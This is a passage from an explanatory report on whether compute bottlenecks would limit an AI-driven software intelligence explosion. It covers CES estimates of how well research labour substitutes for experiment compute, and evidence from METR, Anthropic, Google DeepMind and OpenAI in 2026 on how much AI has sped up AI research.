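The formula most people use for this has a constant elasticity of substitution, which economists shorten to CES. It takes a kind of average of the two inputs. In an ordinary average, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. A CES average can lean towards the scarcer input, so that a shortage of chips holds research back however many researchers there are. In symbols,

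speed = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is labour, both relative to today, so K, L and the speed all equal 1 now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lowering ρ gives the scarcer input more influence. At ρ = 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches there, K^α × L^(1−α), called the Cobb–Douglas function.

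Some sources give the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ. It carries the same information:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

σ is 1 when ρ is zero, above 1 when ρ is positive, and below 1 when ρ is negative.

σ should be high if researchers can find most improvements by deliberate reasoning, because thinking can then substitute for missing tests, and low if improvements come from tests that nobody can skip.

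Suppose a company gets 100 times as much labour but no new chips, and the two inputs have equal weight. If ρ = −0.2, the labour term is 100^(−0.2), or about 0.40, and the chip term stays at 1, so their average is 0.70. Raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives about 6 times the original speed. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the average approaches 0.5, so the speed stays below 0.5^(−5), or 32, times the original.

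| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30x | no ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 10x | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4x | 6x |

A ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total amount. At a ceiling of 6x, a company would make six years' worth of software gains in one year, at least until ideas became harder to find.

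The results depend on compute's weight as much as on ρ. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) argue that in a competitive market this weight should equal compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. With that weight, the 32x ceiling falls to 7.6x and the 6x ceiling to 2.8x. Tom Davidson uses equal weights in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. In a discussion of the note, he points out that companies pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be a hard limit yet. This supports an intermediate weight, but it doesn't show whether a half or two thirds is more accurate.

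Sources also differ in which inputs σ refers to. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* uses it for coding and the rest of a researcher's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for the many separate tasks that make up research, and leaves the compute needed for experiments to later work. Neither source helps settle how well thinking replaces experiments.

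### Estimating σ from what companies buy

If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants the most research for its money should buy 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 1, that is twice as much, so compute's share of the budget stays the same. With σ = 2, it is four times as much, and compute's share rises. With σ = 0, the company buys no extra compute per researcher, because its staff could do nothing useful with it.

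An earlier study of research in general, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed that σ was 1 for compute and scientists, then used compute's share of spending to test the assumption. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then fitted this equation:

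ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, which accounts for any lasting difference between it and the others. The best fit was σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee, and thinking can easily replace experiments.

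Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

A made-up case shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and a company's compute per researcher grows 400-fold. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold fall in price came with a 400-fold rise in compute per researcher, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or 2.6. Now suppose the largest training run also grew 400-fold. A near-frontier experiment takes 400 times as many calculations, each at a tenth of the old price, so it costs 40 times as much. The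 company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, so measured in near-frontier experiments, σ is zero.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers' tests have to grow along with the largest models to stay informative. If they do, the second estimate is the relevant one; otherwise, the first is.

### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

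| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Price of compute adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every version, but 0.89 is below 1, which would put a ceiling on progress even with raw compute. The 0.89 is weak evidence of a ceiling, though, because this version adjusts only the price of compute for better algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which makes compute cheaper than its rental price suggests, but they also increase the useful amount of compute a company has. If algorithms in the made-up case became 100 times as efficient, adjusting the price alone would cut σ from 2.6 to 0.9, while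 adjusting both price and quantity would cut it only to 1.5.

One test favours the second model. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the largest training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. But the second model depends more than the first does on their weakest data, the fixed 1:3 ratio of research to training compute. With a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so experiments per employee vary only when headcount does. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's close fit (R² = 0.98) is only weak evidence for it.

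The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu found reliable wages in company accounts only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay. They also guessed which chips each company was using.

Even with perfect data, the method would have a problem because it assumes that companies can freely choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. A company that can't hire good researchers fast enough may spend the money on chips instead. In the equation, this would count as evidence that researchers and chips are easy to swap.

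Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list Whitfill and Wu's as the only existing estimate of how well labour replaces experiment compute, and call it "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of the paper. The paper argues that nobody knows the right formula, because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI researchers differ from human ones. It suggests a simpler measurement of how much research speeds up when AI becomes slightly more capable. That would show the current effect of better AI, but not where a ceiling lies.

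### The argument from factories

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, people borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's early 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that if AI research were similar, a self-sustaining acceleration would die out before software became even ten times as efficient. Davidson rounds the corresponding ρ from −0.43 to −0.4, which raises the ceiling from 5x to the 6x in the table. He says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2x and 100x.

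Epoch AI considers it unlikely that σ is 1 or more in AI research, though it concedes that the evidence is poor. Two pieces of that evidence come from research itself. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. And over decades, better programming tools have automated much of the coding in science without dramatically accelerating scientific progress. Neither fact measures σ. A company might buy more chips because progress is fast, and tools that speed up coding don't necessarily improve a researcher's judgement.

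Davidson replies that economists measured these values when the ratio of labour to capital was changing by a factor of about two. In a company full of AI researchers, it might change by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the 6x ceiling, but also any other ceiling from the same formula, including the higher ones Davidson prefers. Whitfill and Wu's data cover a much wider range, since training compute grew about a millionfold in their period. But that growth made compute more abundant relative to researchers' thinking, and AI researchers would do the reverse.

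Davidson also notes that economists find more substitution over longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce gets little benefit at first, because the new workers share the old machines. Over the years, its managers reorganise production to use the extra workers. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is why ρ is negative in the short run but close to zero in the long run. Davidson thinks that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks because they think so fast. They could rewrite their software and change who does what that quickly. But to rely on smaller tests, they would first have to establish which ones predict large results, and so far researchers have learned this by running many experiments.

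### Smarter researchers and cheaper experiments

Davidson thinks economic estimates overstate the compute bottleneck, partly because they describe what happens when a firm adds more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. The experiments on research taste support him, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same scores.

Better judgement may be better represented in the formula as extra compute than as extra labour. If a company's researchers learn as much from one experiment as others learn from two, the effect is like having twice as many chips, and the ceiling doubles. This gain is limited. In the earlier example of screening ideas with a 10% hit rate, fairly good judges needed 400 GPU-hours per success and perfect judges needed 100, so perfect screening would raise a 6x ceiling to about 23x. To go higher, the researchers would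 need smaller tests or better ideas. Ho and Whitfill caution that hardly any data exist on how intelligence translates into research, so it is unclear whether one researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones or many more.

Davidson next replies that both inputs grow together, because better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. An argument that assumes one input stays fixed therefore no longer applies.

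Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raised the possibility in 2024 that better software might not much reduce the compute that experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, where only the ratio of experiments to final runs counts, better software makes no difference. A company could avoid this problem by continuing to experiment on models of today's ability instead of larger ones, but only if the results still applied to its best models.

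Better algorithms may also reduce compute requirements less for experiments than for final runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach's work as finding that better algorithms cut compute requirements by about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but by only 1.5x at small scale. At those rates, over five years the compute needed would fall by a factor of nearly 100 for a frontier run but only about eight for a small test.

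*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more cautious position than Davidson's original note. Its authors, who include Davidson, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They also note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do so better. They say only more data can settle the question.

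### Several routes to better AI

In the CES formula, the scarcer input limits research progress when ρ is negative. Davidson suggests that there may instead be several routes to progress, any one of which is enough. A company might learn to extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have its models generate their own training data. Compute would hold the company back only if every route needed a lot of it.

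Some improvements are alternatives in this way, but others are parts of the same process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary steps whose compute adds up. If each step uses half the total and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole method becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step takes as much compute as before. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. Gains from one kind of improvement can also end altogether. For example, fitting a program to its chips can't help further once the chips are fully used.

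Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, and least with new architectures. The routes to progress that Davidson considers open may therefore lead to smaller advances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a May 2025 article by a member of Jack Sanderson's team, goes further and reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer supports only the part about validation, but that part still matters because a company choosing between two routes would want to know in advance which one was more valuable.

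### Are the ceilings believable?

Davidson's most direct objection is that the ceilings are implausibly low. With ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only six times as fast as today. He lists what they could do with the same chips, such as improving every part of the software, stopping bad runs early and having much better ideas. He finds any ceiling below 10x implausible, and even 30x seems rather low to him. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. That range assumes equal weights on researchers and compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of 30x requires a ρ of about −0.12.

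This is mostly a judgement about what very capable researchers could achieve, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. A commenter on Forethought's note offered a stronger argument from history. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labour grew by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs were in balance today, compute would have been very scarce relative to labour in 2012. Doubling the number of researchers then would, by the formula, have sped up progress by only about 1%, which is hard to believe.

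The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but staffed by aliens who think a tenth as fast as people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd if faster and better thinking stopped helping at exactly the human level.

Davidson accepted the historical argument against the version with raw compute, but found it less convincing against the version with near-frontier experiments. He guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has changed little over the decade, so they were never far scarcer than labour. He thought the example of the aliens was a better argument against that version. Its defenders would have to claim that extra chips would be useless to the aliens, even though the aliens could use them to test designs automatically.

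Another reply in the same discussion points out that compute also became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies would therefore have bought more compute per researcher even if compute and researchers were poor substitutes, so the change in that ratio isn't enough to determine σ. Whitfill and Wu use prices for this reason.

Davidson says that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The gap opens sooner than that suggests:

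| Increase in labour | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 10x | 6x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x |
| 100,000x | 316x | 20x |

Compute would still allow a large acceleration in either case. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance, which he calls very tentative, of an extreme acceleration in which effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

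None of these formulas includes the time an experiment takes, which Davidson acknowledges could limit progress even with plenty of chips. Ho and Whitfill make a similar criticism of a standard model of research, which predicts that progress becomes almost instant if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

### Changing the amount of compute on purpose

Ho and Whitfill propose directly measuring how much researchers depend on chips by assigning them compute budgets at random and comparing how much each group discovers. Random assignment would solve the main problem with company data, which is that successful teams may get more chips because they are successful. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials.

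Such a trial would quickly show whether thinking easily replaces compute, but locating a ceiling would be harder. If some teams had their compute cut to a tenth, the formula with equal weights predicts they would work at 43% of their normal speed if ρ is 0.5, 32% if it is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 24% if it is −0.4. The last two values imply very different ceilings, 32x and 6x, but luck affects research results so much that telling 28% from 24% would take a great many teams.

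Adding labour would separate the two cases better. With 10,000 times the labour and the same compute, speed would rise 15x if ρ is −0.2 and 5x if it is −0.4. Nobody can hire people on that scale, but a laboratory might eventually approach it with AI agents. The laboratory would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute for their experiments.

An experiment that varied both the computing budget and the quality of the researcher could show whether better researchers are hurt less by a shortage of chips. Some of the tools for it already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI agent has a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The agent can see what each step costs, and the environment stops any training run when the money runs out. A researcher can change only the budget and measure how the agent's results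 change. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn keep the budget the same and change the researcher.

Observing how much compute agents use is less informative. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same AI agent and model scored higher when they used more of their compute budget, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But an agent may keep going because its search is already going well. And all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed the full 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute, so they had not given up early.

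Only a few companies could extend such experiments to the largest models, because that requires enough compute for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill point out. Those companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on experiment compute spending, by research area and over time, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. They found no public data on what share of companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

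## Research speed inside AI companies in 2026

No leading company has published a randomised trial of how its research depends on chips and labour, but 2026 provided a rough substitute. Within about a year, AI greatly reduced the labour needed for coding and analysis inside these companies. This should have sped up progress a lot if research had been limited by labour, but only a little if it had been limited by experiments. The comparison is rough because the companies were also buying more chips at the time.

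### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it also polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

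In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asked what a 4x productivity gain would mean. One straightforward reading is that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely and put the true figure at about 1.55x, with low confidence.

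Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out the speed-up from the code itself. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. If the two halves combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other, as these results from the model show (σ here has nothing to do with chips):

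| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code is a poor substitute for planning and reading results, researchers spend less of their time coding as AI speeds it up, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to explain how much code they produce. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same output.

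These estimates assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an older one, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that. AI writes longer programs for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with access to AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4x and the researcher's speed-up to 2.1x. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, many of them barely useful. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, which was worth less to begin with. Researchers may also code more because it has become more fun. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so self-reports like those in Anthropic's poll deserve some suspicion.

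Kwa's central guess after these deductions is about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who thought the useful code might have grown only 2.5-fold. By the same square-root rule, that would make researchers 1.6 times as productive.

A randomised comparison avoids the problem of counting lines. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up over the older model. But this was a small pilot, and the task was favourable because, as with FlashAttention, a researcher can time the result almost at once, whereas much of AI research involves waiting for models to train.

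### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether faster researchers produced faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

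METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and the estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

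Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate may not apply to other tasks, because targeted training data can raise benchmark scores a lot without an equal gain elsewhere. Anthropic's models are also close to full marks on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

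The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and including them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7x to 1.9x. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

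METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. AI systems could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, so most of the gain must have come from people working with AI. METR also found no strong bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

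Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators.

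The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. For the threshold to be met, the company has to judge that progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than more compute, is plausibly the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

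### Did AI cause it?

In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for why Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

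If AI assistance had doubled the pace of improvement again, on top of the doubling from reasoning models, the leading company should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled only once. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers.

The comparison works best for the start of Anthropic's speed-up, where METR also suspects causes other than AI. It is less useful for explaining why the faster pace has continued. A new training method can keep producing gains for some time, but those gains can also run out, and AI assistance can then become the main cause. METR had evidence for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders cannot check whether it rules out nostalgebraist's account.

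### Cheaper labour makes chips worth buying

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but thinks METR gave it too much of the credit. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute. He uses a simple formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, with slightly more weight on labour. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company's experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.1x. If the company also quadruples its experiment compute, progress speeds up 4x.

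The company would want to do this because, under the formula, the progress from one extra chip is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. When labour quadruples, an extra chip brings 2.1 times as much progress as before. If the price of chips and the value of progress to the company haven't changed, it should keep buying chips until compute has quadrupled too.

The 4x gain is then the product of 2.14x from labour and 1.87x from compute. Because the two multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives labour 55% and compute 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI credits AI with 44% of the whole acceleration and experiment compute with 36%. The other 20% comes from the other causes METR identifies.

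To get AI's share below half, Tadepalli needs the price of extra chips to stay nearly constant. That is doubtful, since a company that wants many more chips at short notice has to outbid others, or take them from training runs or paying customers. The same formula shows what happens after a fourfold gain in labour if extra chips become more expensive:

| Cost of an extra chip after each doubling of experiment compute | Experiment compute bought | Progress | AI's share of the acceleration |
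|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0x | 4.0x | 44% |
| 1.15 times as high | 2.8x | 3.4x | 50% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0x | 2.9x | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5x | 2.6x | 64% |
| No extra chips available | 1.0x | 2.1x | 80% |

AI's share exceeds half once each doubling raises the price of extra chips by about 15%. Tadepalli's headline claim is therefore sensitive to chip prices, but his broader point still holds, because compute keeps a substantial share even when chips become much more expensive.

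His other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of his post, notes that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, according to Epoch AI's accounts. If the exponents should follow spending, as Ho and Whitfill argued, compute's weight might be two thirds. With constant chip prices, only about 27% of the credit would then go to AI. In the other direction, a company may be slow to move chips between uses. Tadepalli finds a long delay hard to believe, because he expects leading companies to reconsider how they allocate compute every month.

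The largest gap is that he has no figures for the extra experiment compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of customers. Before October 2025, experiment compute was already growing but progress was not speeding up, so experiment compute can explain part of the later acceleration only if it began growing faster.

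Two METR findings do not settle how much AI companies' research depends on compute for experiments. One is about training compute, which is a separate budget. The other is that no bottleneck is in sight, but a company that can keep buying chips for experiments may see no shortage even if its research would slow down badly without them.

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI because they became worth running only when AI could help run them. That would be reasonable for estimating how fast Anthropic would move without AI, but misleading for estimating how much AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. In the example with constant prices, the same fourfold gain in labour gives 4x progress to a company that can buy chips freely and 2.1x to one that can't.

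### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra ran the calculation in the opposite direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and calculating how much more labour it would take.

Overall progress comes from training compute and better software. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software alone would have to improve fast enough to double the pace of overall progress. That means improving three times as fast if software provided half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it provided two thirds. Cotra uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and compute gets no extra growth, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. She then raises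 the estimate to about 10x because a faster company also uses up its easy ideas faster.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report from using the company's internal models. She means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, not that the company has ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's argument lead to very different estimates of how much more productive researchers at the same company have become. If Anthropic increased experiment compute and labour by the same factor, software progress would also rise by that factor. A 2x to 3x gain would then require researchers to be only 2x to 3x as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's 2.5x, although Kwa's figure comes from the spring and the models have since improved. A doubling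 of progress is therefore consistent with either tenfold faster researchers and little extra compute, or threefold faster researchers and about three times the experiments.

Remarks from Anthropic's staff, which Barlark takes from Tadepalli's post, give some support to the picture in which researchers run more experiments. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another said AI let the team run many more experiments at once. A third said code was no longer the bottleneck, only ideas and compute.

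These three remarks are selected, but they fit David Owen's 2024 interviews, in which researchers expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. A shortage of labour seems to have held back research at Anthropic partly by limiting how many experiments people could set up. When AI removed that limit, at least some of the staff ran more tests rather than fewer, better-chosen ones. They would have found that hard without more chips or more efficient use of the ones they had.

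If AI caused much of the speed-up, it is therefore evidence against the view that labour hardly matters. If thinking and coding were already plentiful in 2025, adding more should have changed little. The speed-up does not show how much extra labour could have achieved alone, because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed. Progress also rose by far less than the eightfold increase in code, although some of that gap comes from padding in the code rather than a lack of experiments.

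### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

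One would expect this if experiments were the main limit, but AI may also have saved less labour there. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so AI could write most of the lines without freeing most of the staff's time. The company's index may also differ from Anthropic's in ways that affect the trend.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements are compatible if AI's contribution replaced something else, such as growth in staff, or if it became important only during the autumn. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October figures are stronger evidence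 about the company's speed.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

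These rates show that labour is becoming cheaper, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. An agent that watches a training run well frees a researcher for several hours, but the run takes just as long unless the agent finds a reason to stop it. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, so the doubling since March may partly reflect what they had learned to delegate.

The agents use a growing amount of compute that could otherwise run experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August.

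### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is plausible because a list of what speeds up research would be valuable to a rival. Without that evidence, however, readers have to take the main conclusions largely on trust.

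The material Anthropic removed includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders see whether Anthropic was finding compute multipliers faster or whether its benchmark scores had risen for some other reason. Anthropic also removed details of the bottlenecks METR examined and the forecasts METR saw. Readers therefore know that METR found no strong bottleneck, but not how many experiments were waiting for chips or whether the forecasts assumed that Anthropic would buy more chips.

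METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI use for the project. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

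Publishing all the evidence might not end the disagreement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. The most useful figure for Tadepalli's argument would be Anthropic's monthly experiment compute before and after October 2025. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project. Even a completed check might not have separated experiments from final training runs.

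## From the research process to takeoff speed

Anthropic could buy more chips while AI made its researchers faster, but in a software intelligence explosion, progress has to keep accelerating without additional chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how many experiments the researchers need.

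### More researchers, harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each paper stands for a unit of progress. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

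Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings within eight months, though real software would run into physical limits first.

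The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If labour is the only limit, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this equals 1, because the work and the workforce double together. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. In the example, r is about 0.6 when the work triples and 1.7 when it grows by half.

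Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson take a case where the first doubling lasts a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings last 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five together make the software about 30 times as efficient in under a year. With r = 3, the same four doublings last 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### When the researchers need experiments

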